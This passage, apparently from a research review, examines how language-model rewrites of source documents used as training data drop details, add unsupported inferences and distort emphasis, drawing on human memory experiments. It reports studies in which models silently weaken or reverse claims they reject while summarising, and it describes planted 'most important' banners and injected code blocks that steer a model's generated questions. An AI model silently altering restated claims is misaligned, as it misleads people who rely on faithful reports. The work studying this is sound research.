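The second experiment used yes-or-no questions, such as whether Lisa had played volleyball. The analysis included 139 students. On average, letter writers wrongly credited the roommate they had discussed with 3.14 suitable actions and the other roommate with 2.56. The difference again fell just short of significance, and the pattern didn't differ significantly from that of students who had written a neutral account.

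The third experiment gives better evidence that slant matters. Sixty-two students read about a murder with two suspects. Then 37 wrote a prosecutor's closing speech against one suspect, and 25 wrote down what they could remember about one. Both groups used about the same share of the incriminating facts, 61% in one group and 66% in the other. Yet only the students who wrote speeches later recalled more incriminating facts about the suspect they had written about than about the other suspect, and this difference between the groups was significant. Practice can't explain the difference, because both groups had practised recalling those facts about equally. The speechwriters' errors also tended to incriminate the suspect, for example by turning neutral or favourable facts into incriminating ones, but the evidence that they did this more than the other group was weaker.

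In the last experiment, 16 students were asked to write a general complaint about a roommate without mentioning particular events, and 81% of them mentioned none. They later recalled an average of 3.8 annoying things about that roommate and 2.2 about the other, but about the same number of sociable things about each. This result also narrowly missed significance in the main analysis. The experiment had no neutral group, and students may have silently gone over the events while they wrote.

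Tversky and Marsh conclude that a slanted retelling reorganises the story around a theme, which people then use when they try to remember it. The results of the four experiments are generally consistent, which makes them more persuasive together than any one alone, but the effects are small. Retelling some facts didn't make people worse at recalling the others.

In *The Memorial Consequences of Retellings and Their Underlying Cognitive Mechanisms*, a doctoral dissertation supervised by Marsh, Eslick (2011) tested whether telling a story affects memory more than practising the same facts. Participants read about two houses and two restaurants. Half then wrote elaborate advertisements for one house and one restaurant, while the other half listed the good points of one house and one restaurant. Twenty minutes later, the 100 people in the analysis correctly recalled 56% of the key details about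 the places they had written about and 45% of those about the other places. Writing advertisements improved recall no more than listing good points did.

The advertisements averaged 13.4 additions that weren't tied to any particular detail in the story, and the lists averaged 6.0. In the final recall, the averages fell to 2.1 and 2.8. People evidently left out most of their embellishments when they switched from selling a house to remembering a story. However, all the key details were favourable and both groups wrote to promote the places, so the experiment couldn't show whether slant makes people remember one side better than the other. Eslick suggests that people might include more of the embellishments after a longer delay, because they could forget that they had invented them.

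### Remembering what the text never stated

Some additions come from combining things that a text does state. In an experiment by Bransford and Franks (1971), people heard sentences that each gave part of a larger idea. For example, they heard that the ants were in the kitchen and that the jelly was sweet, but never the complete sentence saying that the ants in the kitchen ate the sweet jelly on the table. On a later test, they were especially confident that they had heard the complete sentence.

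The complete sentence is accurate, so the listeners were mistaken only about what they had heard. The psychologist Ira Hyman, whom Ost and Costall quote, likewise says that such errors preserve the basic idea of the original, though they don't match it. EntiGraph's writer combines scattered facts on purpose, and a model that learned to do this correctly would gain something useful.

Other additions come from what people knew beforehand. Sulin and Dooling (1974) gave people a short passage about a ruthless leader, named as Adolf Hitler for some readers and as the invented Gerald Martin for others. Those given Hitler's name were more likely to "recognise" sentences that fitted what they knew about him but weren't in the passage. Tversky and Marsh cite a later experiment by Dooling and Christiaansen (1977) with the same result. They also describe an experiment in which readers who learned the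 motive behind a character's actions, such as an unplanned pregnancy, recalled more related events that weren't in the story.

An added sentence about Hitler may well be true, unlike the changes to "The War of the Ghosts". But the passage doesn't support it, and a test that checks answers only against historical facts would count it as correct.

### Does a later version replace the original?

Misleading information can change what people report about an event, but psychologists disagree about whether it changes the original memory. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) describe experiments in which a question assumed that an object had been present at an event. People who had answered the question were more likely to say later that they had seen the object. One explanation is that the information in the question became part of their memory of the event and altered it.

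McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) argued that this doesn't follow from the results. Suppose that witnesses see a thief with a hammer and some later read that it was a screwdriver. A test asks them to choose between the two. If 40% remember the hammer and the rest guess, witnesses who read nothing misleading will score

*40% + ½ × 60% = 70%*

Now suppose that the misleading report has no effect on anyone's memory of the hammer. Among the 60% who don't remember it, half remember reading "screwdriver" and choose that. The other half guess. The misled group scores

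*40% + ½ × 30% = 55%*

The witnesses who read "screwdriver" score 15 points lower, even though none of them has lost a memory of the hammer. McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore used a test that left out the misleading option, which in this example would mean choosing between a hammer and a wrench. Having read "screwdriver" would give witnesses no reason to prefer either, so both groups should score 70% unless the report had damaged the original memory. In their experiments, misled participants chose the original object about as often as the others did.

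The same test could help with a model that has trained on both a source text and a faulty rewrite. If the model repeats the rewrite's error and answers that the Halvern ferry runs in summer, it might still have learned "winter" from the source. Researchers could ask it to choose between "all winter" and "only on Tuesdays", and check whether it chooses "all winter" more often than a copy that never trained on the source. They would need this comparison because "all winter" is the likelier answer even for a model that has never trained on any text about this ferry.

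### How people differ from models

The people in these experiments retold stories from memory, whereas a model usually writes with the source text in its prompt and does not need to recall it. Human retellings therefore give only weak grounds for expecting errors at the writing step. However, Belem and colleagues' paraphrases show that models do make some errors there.

Retelling can also change the memory of the person who does it, but writing a rewrite doesn't change a model's weights. The weights change only during training, in small adjustments called *gradient steps*. The students who complained about a roommate in general terms could still recall events they had left out of the letter, because they had read the story. A model trained only on such letters couldn't learn those events. It would also often train on hundreds of rewrites, while the students wrote one letter each.

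People forget over six months, but a stored model doesn't change unless someone trains it further. O'Neill and colleagues' model failed on earlier facts after training on later ones, so the nearest equivalent of Bergman and Roediger's long delay is further training on other documents.

These differences affect the choice of test material. "The War of the Ghosts" appears in so many books and web pages that most models have probably trained on it already. An invented document avoids this problem.

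### Five hypotheses about models

Each hypothesis below could be true of the writing step, the training step, or both. Researchers can test the writing step by comparing the rewrites with the source text, and the training step by training a model on rewrites they have already checked and measuring what it learned.

The simplest hypothesis is that *details drop out*. It predicts that rewrites will leave out names, numbers and qualifications more often than main points, and that the trained model will fail on those details more often even when the rewrites include them. It would count against this hypothesis if coverage were high and the model answered questions about details and main points equally well. Many rewrites can make up for random omissions. If each rewrite has a 40% chance of leaving out a detail, independently of the others, the chance that ten rewrites all omit it is 0.4¹⁰, or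 about 1 in 10,000. But if the model leaves out the same detail every time because it seems unimportant, more rewrites won't help.

Bartlett's results suggest that *odd facts become ordinary*. Some psychologists explain this drift as Bayesian inference, in which people combine what they read with what they already expected. A fair test would use two versions of a document that differ in one fact, such as whether a ferry runs only in winter or only in summer. If the writer changes "winter" to "summer" more often than the reverse, that supports the hypothesis for the writing step. If both changes are equally common, that counts against it.

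The training step is harder to test, because a model that has learned nothing will also answer "summer". Stronger evidence would be a model that first learns "winter" from accurate rewrites and then returns to "summer" after training on unrelated documents. If it instead gives various wrong answers, it has probably just forgotten. When a model forgets a fact for which it has no clear expectation, like the name of a pier, its wrong answers should not favor any particular alternative.

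Tversky and Marsh's experiments suggest the hypothesis that *models learn the slant of a retelling*. To test it, researchers could write two sets of rewrites about the roommates, one complaining about a roommate and the other recommending the same roommate. Both sets would need exactly the same facts, because a model can't be expected to know about sociable habits it never saw. Researchers would train a copy of the model on each set and ask both copies neutral questions. The hypothesis would gain support if the copy trained on complaints blamed that roommate for more of the other roommate's annoying habits. Equally accurate factual answers from both copies would count against it, even if one copy described the roommate less kindly.

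A fourth hypothesis is that *models learn inferences as facts*. A rewrite might include the inference that fares will rise, based on the ferry's loss in 2024. If the trained model then states that the document announced higher fares, that supports the hypothesis. If it presents higher fares only as a possible consequence and, when asked, answers that the document didn't mention them, that counts against it. Researchers should also test inferences that appear in no rewrite. Bransford and Franks' participants combined sentences they had heard, while Sulin and Dooling's drew on outside knowledge, and a model might do only one of these.

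The last hypothesis is that *the source is forgotten* while the fact remains. Psychologists call working out where a memory came from *source monitoring*, and Eslick cites research in which people misled by a text later believed they had seen its contents in the original event. Testing this in a model requires rewrites that name the document alongside each fact. Otherwise the model never has a chance to learn the connection, and failing to name the document isn't forgetting. The hypothesis is supported if the trained model can state the fact but names the wrong document or none, and the evidence counts against it if the model names the right document about as reliably as it states the fact.

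## How accurate and complete are the rewrites?

Comparing rewrites with their source by hand is slow, and the rewriting methods produce millions of sentences. Researchers therefore read a small sample or have another model check the rewrites.

### Looking for support in the source

For EntiGraph, Yang and colleagues drew 150 random sentences from the 455 million tokens that GPT-4 Turbo had written. Team members marked 53.2% of the sentences as subjective, then checked the others against the source articles and found support for 94.4% of them. The paper gives only percentages, which correspond to about 80 subjective sentences and about 66 supported ones among the other 70.

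So only about four sentences failed. With such a small sample, the true share of unsupported sentences could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 11.1%. If a sentence averages 25 tokens, EntiGraph produced about 18 million sentences, and about 8.5 million of them were not subjective. If 5.6% of those were unsupported, that would be nearly half a million statements, or about 1,800 per article.

The check sampled only 150 sentences from 265 articles, fewer than one per article, so it can't show whether such errors are scattered or whether GPT-4 Turbo repeatedly made the same mistake about an article. Repeated mistakes would do more harm.

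Yang and colleagues didn't look for support for the subjective sentences. They point out that interpretation is part of understanding a text, which is why literature exams test it. But an opinion can contain a factual claim. In one of the paper's examples, based on an article about dentistry, GPT-4 Turbo calls the interplay between enamel and fluoride "a telling one" because it underpins a significant shift. Readers may disagree about whether it is telling, but they can check whether the article describes such a shift.

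Yang and colleagues suggest that the error rate was low because the articles were simple for a model as strong as GPT-4 Turbo, and that a complex research paper might cause more errors. They didn't run the same check on the rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B, which come closer to a model writing its own training text.

### Smaller writers and harder documents

In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) tested smaller models as writers on more technical material. They used the procedure from Cartridges, a method for compressing documents into a memory that a model can reuse. A model receives a passage with one of five kinds of prompt, writes a request about the passage, and answers it. The prompts call for a factual question, a summary, a conversion into a structured format, a practical use or a creative discussion.

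The sources were the Cartridges paper, the medical records of ten patients (the LongHealth collection) and 16 research papers (from the QASPER collection). The researchers generated about 4,000 requests for the Cartridges paper and 65,000 for each of the other two. Qwen3-32B then judged whether each request had a basis in its passage.

| Writer and source | Grounded | Hallucinated | Template left unfilled |
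|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Cartridges paper | 70.9% | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, patient records | 74.7% | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, research papers | 94.7% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Cartridges paper | 86.8% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, patient records | 88.2% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, research papers | 95.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because some requests received none of these labels. An unfilled template is a request in which the model copied a placeholder from the prompt, such as the one for a section's name, without filling it in. The larger model never did this. It also hallucinated less on the patient records, but hardly less on the Cartridges paper.

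These figures aren't accuracy rates, because the judge saw only the passage and the request. "When does the Halvern ferry run?" would count as grounded even if the model then answered "in summer". The judge was also lenient with practical and creative requests, which passed if they drew on any concept in the passage. A hallucinated request might contain no false statement, but it can lead to a false answer, because if the passage contains nothing on the subject, the model must either admit this or answer from its prior.

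EntiGraph's 94.4% isn't comparable with the 71% to 96% in the table. For EntiGraph, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote stories and magazine articles, while the Qwen models worked on research papers and medical records. People checked whether EntiGraph's statements were supported, whereas a model checked whether the Qwen requests were about something in the passage. The 94.4% also leaves out the subjective half of the sample.

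Results varied widely even with the same writer and judge. Qwen3-32B hallucinated in 11.8% of its requests about the Cartridges paper but only 1.0% of those about the other research papers. Passage length may be one reason. The Cartridges passages were only 512 to 1,024 tokens long, and short passages often have no heading. Several prompts told the model to make clear which section it was asking about, so it may have made up section titles, which the judge counted as hallucinations.

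Alimaskina and colleagues found that the kind of prompt matters too. They gave Qwen3-32B an invented table with 600 cells and had it write 5,000 requests with each kind of prompt.

| What the prompt asked for | Hallucinated requests | Cells covered, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| A factual question | 0.5% | 504 |
| A summary | 47.8% | 385 |
| A structured format | 62.9% | 187 |
| A practical use | 56.4% | 19 |
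| A creative discussion | 90.4% | 0 |

Varied rewrites may help a model learn, but most of the variety in this table's rewrites came from requests with no basis in the source. A price list or a table of test results may need only factual questions.

### What the writer leaves out

A set of rewrites can be accurate and still omit much of the document. Alimaskina and colleagues measured coverage as the share of the source's text that supported at least one request. Coverage reached 93% to 94% on the Cartridges paper, 76% to 86% on the patient records and 78% to 82% on the other research papers. Early requests accounted for most of this coverage, and later ones were mainly based on text already covered.

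The patient records contain about 114,000 tokens, so 65,000 requests is more than one for every two tokens. Even so, between 14% and 24% of the text supported none of the requests. The share of facts missed may be smaller, because the judge marked only the shortest stretch of text that justified each request, and filler between facts would often count as uncovered.

The invented table gives a count of facts instead. After 5,000 factual questions, 96 of the 600 cells had still not come up. If each question had picked a cell at random, the chance of missing any given cell would have been

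*(1 − 1/600)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00024*

and the expected number of missed cells would have been 0.14. The model evidently preferred some cells to others. Coverage was still rising at the end, so more questions would have found more of the missing cells, but far more slowly than random choice would.

Switching prompts helped only to a limited extent, because different prompts led to the same passages. For each pair of prompts, the researchers divided the amount of text that both had used by the amount that either had used. The average ratio was 0.55 to 0.68 on the Cartridges paper and about 0.39 to 0.46 on the longer collections. This is more overlap than chance would produce, though prompts that cover much of a document are bound to overlap somewhat. If the five prompts covered equal amounts of the Cartridges paper, chose their text independently and together reached 93% of it, each would cover about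 41%, and the expected ratio for two of them would be only 0.26.

A passage's appearance affects how often a model draws on it. The passages behind the requests often contained numbers, headings and leftover markup, but research papers are full of these, so that alone doesn't prove a preference. Alimaskina and colleagues tested for one using the Cartridges paper. In each extract, they placed a banner reading "MOST IMPORTANT PASSAGE IN THIS EXCERPT" above a short paragraph that didn't stand out. The share of questions that drew on the paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%, although its content hadn't changed.

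Worthless text can attract questions in the same way. The researchers scattered copies of a block of web code, with made-up names and figures, through the documents. On average across six models, 85% of the questions the models wrote from the Cartridges paper were then about the block. The share was 53% for the patient records and 62% for the other papers. Choosing a sentence for each question in advance lowered these shares, but some questions were still about the block. Source text that resembles an instruction can also change how the model answers the questions.

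Rewrites can distort a document through the facts they select, even when every sentence in them is true. Suppose a model writes 100 correct question-answer pairs about the Halvern ferry passage, with 70 about the loss in 2024, 20 about the pier, 10 about children's fares and none about the sailing season. If someone asks a model trained on these pairs when the ferry runs, it will probably fall back on its prior and answer "in summer", which contradicts the source.

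The rewrites also change the emphasis. Only one of the passage's four sentences is about the loss, but 70% of the training pairs are, so the model may say too much about money when asked to describe the ferry. This resembles the slanted letters in Tversky and Marsh's experiments.

Selection can also separate a claim from its limits. A long document might state on page 2 that a ferry runs all winter, and on page 9 that it stays in port during storms. A question-answer pair based on page 2 alone is faithful to that page but too broad for the document. Methods that show the writer one short passage at a time make this more likely. Alimaskina and colleagues did not train models on their requests, so they didn't measure how much of this distortion a trained model would learn.

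### Lost limits and hedges

A model can also leave out a limit that the source states. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for broader conclusions in the summaries. For example, a text might report that a drug reduced pain in a trial of 40 adults, and the summary might state that the drug reduces pain.

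Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt explicitly asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in model summaries as in human ones, which doesn't necessarily make one 4.85 times as likely. For example, if 20% of human summaries contained a broad generalisation, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds for the models would then be 1.21, which corresponds to 55% of their summaries, or a little under three times as many.

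Summaries are an imperfect stand-in for the rewrites that models train on, because a summary has to leave things out and can easily drop details such as the number of people in a trial. A paraphrase can be as long as the original. EntiGraph's text was about 350 times as long as its source, so a limit that one rewrite drops may survive in another. Rates measured on summaries probably overstate the problem for long retellings.

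They are more relevant to question-answer pairs and lists of implications, which also reduce a passage to short statements. The need to save space doesn't fully explain the errors, because the models Belem and colleagues tested often overstated certainty even when paraphrasing single sentences.

A check like EntiGraph's could easily miss such errors. The text about the trial reports that the drug reduced pain, so a person checking the sentence "the drug reduces pain" against it might well accept the sentence. To find lost limits, the person must also check whether the rewrite claims more than the source.

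### Restating claims the model rejects

Models can also weaken or even reverse a claim that contradicts their beliefs. To test this, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of short documents for *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026). The documents in each pair differ only in their central claim, which agrees with models' beliefs in one and contradicts them in the other. Both present the claim as the conclusion of a large study.

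The researchers asked 22 versions of various models to summarise the documents. Another model judged whether each summary reported the claim as written. A summary also passed if it reported the claim faithfully and added a clearly separate disclaimer. The measure of interest is

*gap = faithful summaries when the claim agrees (%) − faithful summaries when it conflicts (%)*

A gap of zero means that the model's own view does not affect how faithfully it summarises. When simply asked for a summary, every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, faithfully summarising 99.0% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of the others. Larger models tended to have larger gaps. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for the 70B version.

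The gap combines failures that would affect training very differently. When documents made false or harmful claims about subjects such as health or social groups, Claude Sonnet refused to summarise 46.6% of them and reversed the claim without notice in only 1.3%. A refusal is easy to detect and remove, and it only reduces coverage. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, reversed the claim without notice in 46.9% of such cases. Training a model on those summaries would teach it the opposite of what the documents said.

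The figure was only 6.2% before Tulu 3 70B went through direct preference optimisation. PASTA used the same training method to stop a model from adding claims, so the method's effect on faithfulness depends on which answers the training favours. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated this stage for a model of their own, with faithful summaries as the preferred answers, its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

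Some of their other tasks are closer than summaries to the rewrites in this field. One task asked models to answer a question from the document in one sentence. Across 19 open models, the average gap was 30.6 points for sensitive subjects, 9.5 for ordinary facts and mathematics, and 0.5 for topics on which models have no firm view. Another asked models to copy the conclusion nearly word for word. Most open models had their smallest gaps on this task, but Claude Sonnet's gap grew to 45.4 points.

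Models sometimes silently alter text they were asked to restate, but these rates don't apply to ordinary documents, because the researchers chose claims that models would reject and stated them as confidently as possible. A software manual contains few claims that a model has learned to treat as dangerous. The 9.5 points for ordinary facts and mathematics are a better guide to how a model might handle a surprising fact in such a manual, though those documents also contained deliberate falsehoods.

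Outright reversals almost disappeared when seven models were given 328 real posts containing health misinformation. Two of their 4,592 responses silently reversed the claim. When asked directly for a summary, the models were still unfaithful to 37% to 46% of the posts, mostly because they added hedges, such as writing that the author "claims" something the post called "confirmed". The posts had no matching versions that the models would agree with, so some of the unfaithfulness may come from general summarizing errors.

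Explicitly telling models to be faithful raised the share of faithful summaries by a median of 8.8 points across fifteen models but lowered it for five of them. One of the five was Gemma 3 12B. Without the instruction, it had often reported a sensitive claim accurately and then added a disclaimer. The instruction ruled out opinions and outside knowledge, and the model's faithfulness on sensitive subjects fell by 26.3 points.

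A separate disclaimer is an honest way to disagree in a summary, but in a rewrite meant for training it adds a warning that the source doesn't contain. A model trained on hundreds of these rewrites may learn the objection along with the claim. Zahraei and colleagues therefore score some text as faithful that would not be faithful as training material.

### When rewriting improves the facts

Developers also rewrite web pages on a huge scale to train models from scratch. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a method called REWIRE, in which Llama 3.3 70B reasoned about the purpose of each web page and then wrote an improved version. They kept the 10% of rewrites that a quality filter rated highest and mixed them with good original pages. Models trained on this mix had more knowledge, whereas rewrites full of falsehoods would be expected to reduce it.

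They tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to check whether models repeat common falsehoods, and on a collection of general knowledge tests.

| Model and training text | TruthfulQA, one correct answer | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, original pages | 18.5% | 44.0% |
| 3B, original pages and rewrites | 21.3% | 45.7% |
| 7B, original pages | 23.4% | 51.3% |
| 7B, original pages and rewrites | 26.6% | 54.3% |

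Adding rewrites raised every score by about two to three points, so rewriting at this scale need not make models less accurate about the world. However, the improvement may not come from the rewrites' accuracy, because the mixture contained twice as much distinct text, while the models trained only on original pages went through the same pages about four times.

The scores also don't measure whether the rewrites were faithful, because none of the questions is about what a particular page said. If Llama corrects an error in a page, the rewrite becomes less faithful, but the trained model's score may go up. Nguyen and colleagues didn't aim for fidelity. They prompted Llama to use details from the original where useful, and they acknowledge that the rewrites may contain new knowledge.

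One of their examples begins with a spam page, a jumble of unrelated words around search phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". Llama turned it into a tidy guide with three ways to put a spreadsheet into OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. The guide may well be correct, but the page contains no instructions to support it.

The researchers scored how similar the rewrites were in meaning to the original pages, and they present another example as a case of high similarity. According to the original page, surgery with little blood loss saves money by reducing the need for transfusions. The rewrite repeats this in better English but adds a claim that isn't in the original, that such surgery lowers the risk of complications from transfusions. The addition is plausible and on topic, so it barely affects a similarity score, and a model that learned it might even do better on a test of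 medical knowledge.

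## What happens when a rewrite draws conclusions the source does not support?

The claim about complications from transfusions was an unrequested addition to a web page, but other methods, such as SEAL and EntiGraph, use prompts that explicitly call for additions. The model writing them has to go beyond the wording of the source, and some of its conclusions will be better supported than others.

### Four kinds of implication

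Suppose that Halvern is in the northern hemisphere, which the ferry passage doesn't mention. A model listing implications of the passage might write these four sentences:

| Implication | Support |
|---|---|
| Adults pay more than children. | Follows from the text alone |
| The ferry doesn't run in July. | Follows with true background knowledge |
| The ferry company will raise its fares. | Merely plausible |
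| The ferry earns most of its money from summer visitors. | False |

A reader can infer from the passage alone that adults pay more. The sentence about July also requires knowing where Halvern is. If Halvern were in New Zealand, July would fall within the sailing season and the sentence would be false. A company that lost money might raise its fares, but it might also cut sailings or find a subsidy. The sentence about summer visitors contradicts the passage, although it would be true of many lake ferries.

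A statement can be true without being faithful to its source. The July sentence is true, but the passage doesn't establish it, so someone checking it would need a map as well as the passage to accept it. A statement can also be faithful but false. If the ferry began running all year after the passage was written, "the ferry does not sail in midsummer" would still follow from the passage even though it was no longer true.

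A rewrite usually doesn't show where the model used background knowledge. The rewrite contains only the conclusion, so a reader can't tell that the conclusion depends on Halvern's location, or whether the model used the correct location.

### Deductive closure training

Zweiger and colleagues took the idea of training on implications from Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Ordinary training makes the statements in the training text more probable, but not necessarily their consequences, so this method writes out the consequences and trains on those too. It has four steps:

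1. The model reads a starting statement, called a seed, and lists statements that follow from it and statements that contradict it.
2. The model estimates how likely each statement is to be true.
3. An algorithm labels every statement true or false, choosing the most probable combination that is consistent. If the seed is true, all its implications must be true and all its contradictions false.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

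For example, suppose the seed is "the Halvern ferry stops for the summer", the implication is "the ferry does not sail in midsummer" and the contradiction is "the ferry runs all summer". A model that expects lake ferries to run in summer might give them probabilities of 30%, 20% and 80%. If the seed is true, only one labelling is consistent, and its score is

*0.3 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.012*

If the seed is false, the best labelling rejects the implication and accepts the contradiction:

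*(1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.448*

The algorithm would therefore reject the passage and train the model on the model's own prediction. This can be useful when the model wrote the seed, because the method can correct the model's mistakes. When the seed comes from a trusted document, Akyürek and colleagues avoid the problem by having the algorithm always treat the seed as true.

Fixing the seed weakens the check in another way, though. The formula then requires everything the model listed as an implication to be true, whether or not it follows. Only an optional step can catch a bad inference: the model rechecks each pair of statements and discards the pairs where it judges the connection doubtful.

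Akyürek and colleagues checked 100 implications and contradictions by hand and found 74 valid. Their extra filtering step removed 20 of the 26 invalid statements, but also 47 of the 74 valid ones. The invalid share fell from 26% to 18% (6 of the remaining 33), a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers also tested whether Llama 2 7B could use new, deliberately false facts to answer questions that also required other knowledge. They compared two ways of writing the training text. The model either listed implications of each new fact, or first listed related facts and then drew conclusions from the related facts and the new fact together. The researchers judged samples of both by hand.

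| | Implications only | Related facts first |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly follow from the new fact | 30% | 36% |
| Plausible given the new fact | 78% | 69% |
| Add the model's own knowledge | 24% | 33% |
| Correct answers after training on 1,000 new facts | 8.1% | 12.3% |

Training on the new facts alone gave 4.1%, so both kinds of implication helped, though all the scores were low. Only about a third of the implications strictly followed, and 22% to 31% were implausible. The method with more implausible implications got the better test score, probably because the questions required background knowledge and this method supplied more of it.

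One of the new facts linked Chauncey Billups, a former American basketball player, to pesäpallo, a Finnish game similar to baseball. The model inferred that Billups was born in Finland because pesäpallo is popular there. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The prompt may have encouraged such leaps. Its worked example starts from the invented fact that Stephen Hawking was born and raised in Russia, and lists his having a Russian passport among the "logical implications".

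### Why it helps to spell out conclusions

Two studies from 2025 tested stated conclusions using facts the model could not already know. Lampinen and colleagues, whose celebrity experiment showed that models recall facts poorly in reverse, also used facts about nonsense words. One set contained 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples. They then tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, rated "glon are less dangerous than femp" as more probable than the opposite.

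A larger set described 110 categories of animals and objects. The researchers kept the real relationships between the categories but replaced the words, so dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The 2,200 training documents might state in one place that gruds are abmes and in another that abmes are rony. The researchers tested whether the model had learned that gruds are rony.

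The researchers had a model write rephrasings and consequences of these texts, then added its output to the training data. This improved results on reversed facts and on conclusions drawn from two facts, often beyond what the model achieved with the texts in its prompt. On the fictional celebrities, accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly perfect. The model still had difficulty with questions about categories for which the training text gave only one fact.

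Lampinen and colleagues explain that the training data already implied the consequences without stating them. When the training text also states the reversed comparison, the model only has to recall it rather than infer it.

These results mainly support training on conclusions that follow from the text alone. The prompt for single sentences told the writer to use only logic and language, and the nonsense words made background knowledge almost useless. The paper doesn't report how many of the generated conclusions were wrong.

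In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) used more realistic material. They invented 75 news items about mathematics, programming, discoveries, records and world events, and wrote five multiple-choice questions for each. Qwen2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, then wrote their own training text in three forms: paraphrases, paragraphs about implications, and question-answer pairs. The models wrote 1,024 short training conversations per news item in each form.

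Paraphrases helped the 14B model little, paragraphs about implications helped considerably, and question-answer pairs helped most. In mathematics and programming, the larger models did almost as well after training on question-answer pairs as they did with the news in their prompt. Like Lampinen and colleagues, the researchers show most scores only as charts, so the exact gains are hard to state.

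Some of the questions show that a writer banned from using background knowledge could never produce a worked example. One news item defines "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as *(x + y) × y*, and it follows by arithmetic that the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Another announces that NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, now accepts "dim" as another name for "axis". Predicting what a program with "dim" will do requires knowing what "axis" does, which isn't in the news item.

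The paragraphs about implications were more speculative. One news item was about Salmokiller, a virus that makes raw chicken safe to eat. A 3B model wrote that the virus could create jobs in the poultry industry and might upset the microbes in soil and water. Another item defined the "sumgit transform", the logarithm of a running total. A 7B model wrote that it could be a powerful tool for analysing data over time, although the definition gives no reason to think so.

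Speculation might explain why these paragraphs taught less than question-answer pairs. The prompt for questions asked the writer to test knowledge of the news, while the prompt for implications invited it to reflect on wider effects. But the paragraphs and the pairs also differ in format, and the test consisted of questions, so the experiment can't show whether speculation or format made the difference.

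Both studies also found that models learn more from a conclusion when its evidence isn't beside it. When Park and colleagues put the news item before the conclusion in each training conversation, almost all the benefit disappeared. They suggest that the news makes the conclusion easy to predict, which leaves training little to adjust. Lampinen and colleagues found that splitting rewritten documents into separate sentences improved learning, and offer a similar explanation. But a conclusion on its own, such as "The ferry company will raise its fares", doesn't show what it was based on, so it looks just like a fact from the passage.

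### What a test score rewards

SEAL reinforces whichever list of implications gives the model the best test score. Suppose the test on a passage has five questions, each about a different fact. One list has ten correct implications and covers three of the tested facts. Another has 16 implications and covers four of the tested facts, but four of its implications are false statements about untested facts. If the model learns everything it reads, it scores 60% with the first list and 80% with the second, so SEAL would reinforce the second list.

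The second list won because it covered more, as longer lists tend to do. Its false statements neither helped nor hurt it. The SEAL results are consistent with this, since asking for a long list raised scores, and the example lists in the paper become more detailed as reinforcement continues. If one statement in ten is false, a list that is twice as long will contain twice as many false statements.

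The score gives some protection, because a false implication about a tested fact will usually lower it, but it gives none against false implications about facts the questions don't cover. Zweiger and colleagues point out that most documents come without questions, and suggest that the model could write its own with the passage in context. A model that misreads the passage might then put the same mistake in its implications and its answer key, and training would reward the mistake.

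None of these studies measured how often a trained model repeats false implications from the rewrites, so the rate is unknown. Akyürek and colleagues counted invalid implications but didn't test which ones the model repeated, and Alimaskina and colleagues didn't train a model on their requests.

### Four errors or forty

How much harm false statements do should depend on whether they agree with each other. Suppose a model writes 50 rewrites that each mention when the ferry runs. In one case, 4 of them are wrong and give 4 different answers (spring, summer, autumn and the whole year). In another, 40 are wrong and all give the same answer, summer. The table adds a third case, for a fact that can be wrong in many ways, such as a date.

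| Errors in 50 rewrites | Correct version | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| Four, all different | 46 rewrites (92%) | 1 rewrite (2%) |
| Forty, all different | 10 rewrites (20%) | 1 rewrite (2%) |
| Forty, all the same | 10 rewrites (20%) | 40 rewrites (80%) |

A model that reproduces these frequencies and gives its most probable answer will be right in the first two cases, even though 80% of the rewrites in the second are wrong. It will be wrong in the third. Forty scattered errors still make the model much less certain, so it will often be wrong if it picks answers at random according to their probabilities.

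Slips, such as a miscopied digit, cause scattered errors, but a prior pushes every rewrite toward the same mistake, so writing more doesn't help. Suppose each rewrite independently has a 60% chance of saying summer, which is wrong, and a 40% chance of saying winter, which is correct. With five rewrites, there is a 32% chance that most are correct. With 51, the chance falls to about 7%, and with 501 it is practically zero. More rewrites bring the share of errors closer to the writer's error rate, but they don't lower that rate.

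A filter that removes minority versions doesn't help either, because it would delete the four errors in the first case but the ten correct rewrites in the third. Researchers who implant false facts on purpose use this kind of agreement among false statements. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes generating many different chats that all reinforce the same false fact, such as one about baking.

No published study seems to have tested this directly, by training a model on rewrites of a document in which a known share of the rewrites' statements are false and measuring which of the false statements it learned. The evidence therefore comes from other kinds of training text.

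Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, comes closest to comparing scattered with shared errors. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Some models were trained on random errors and others on errors that all came from one false rule for each type of problem. He measured how much probability the correct solution received compared with all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

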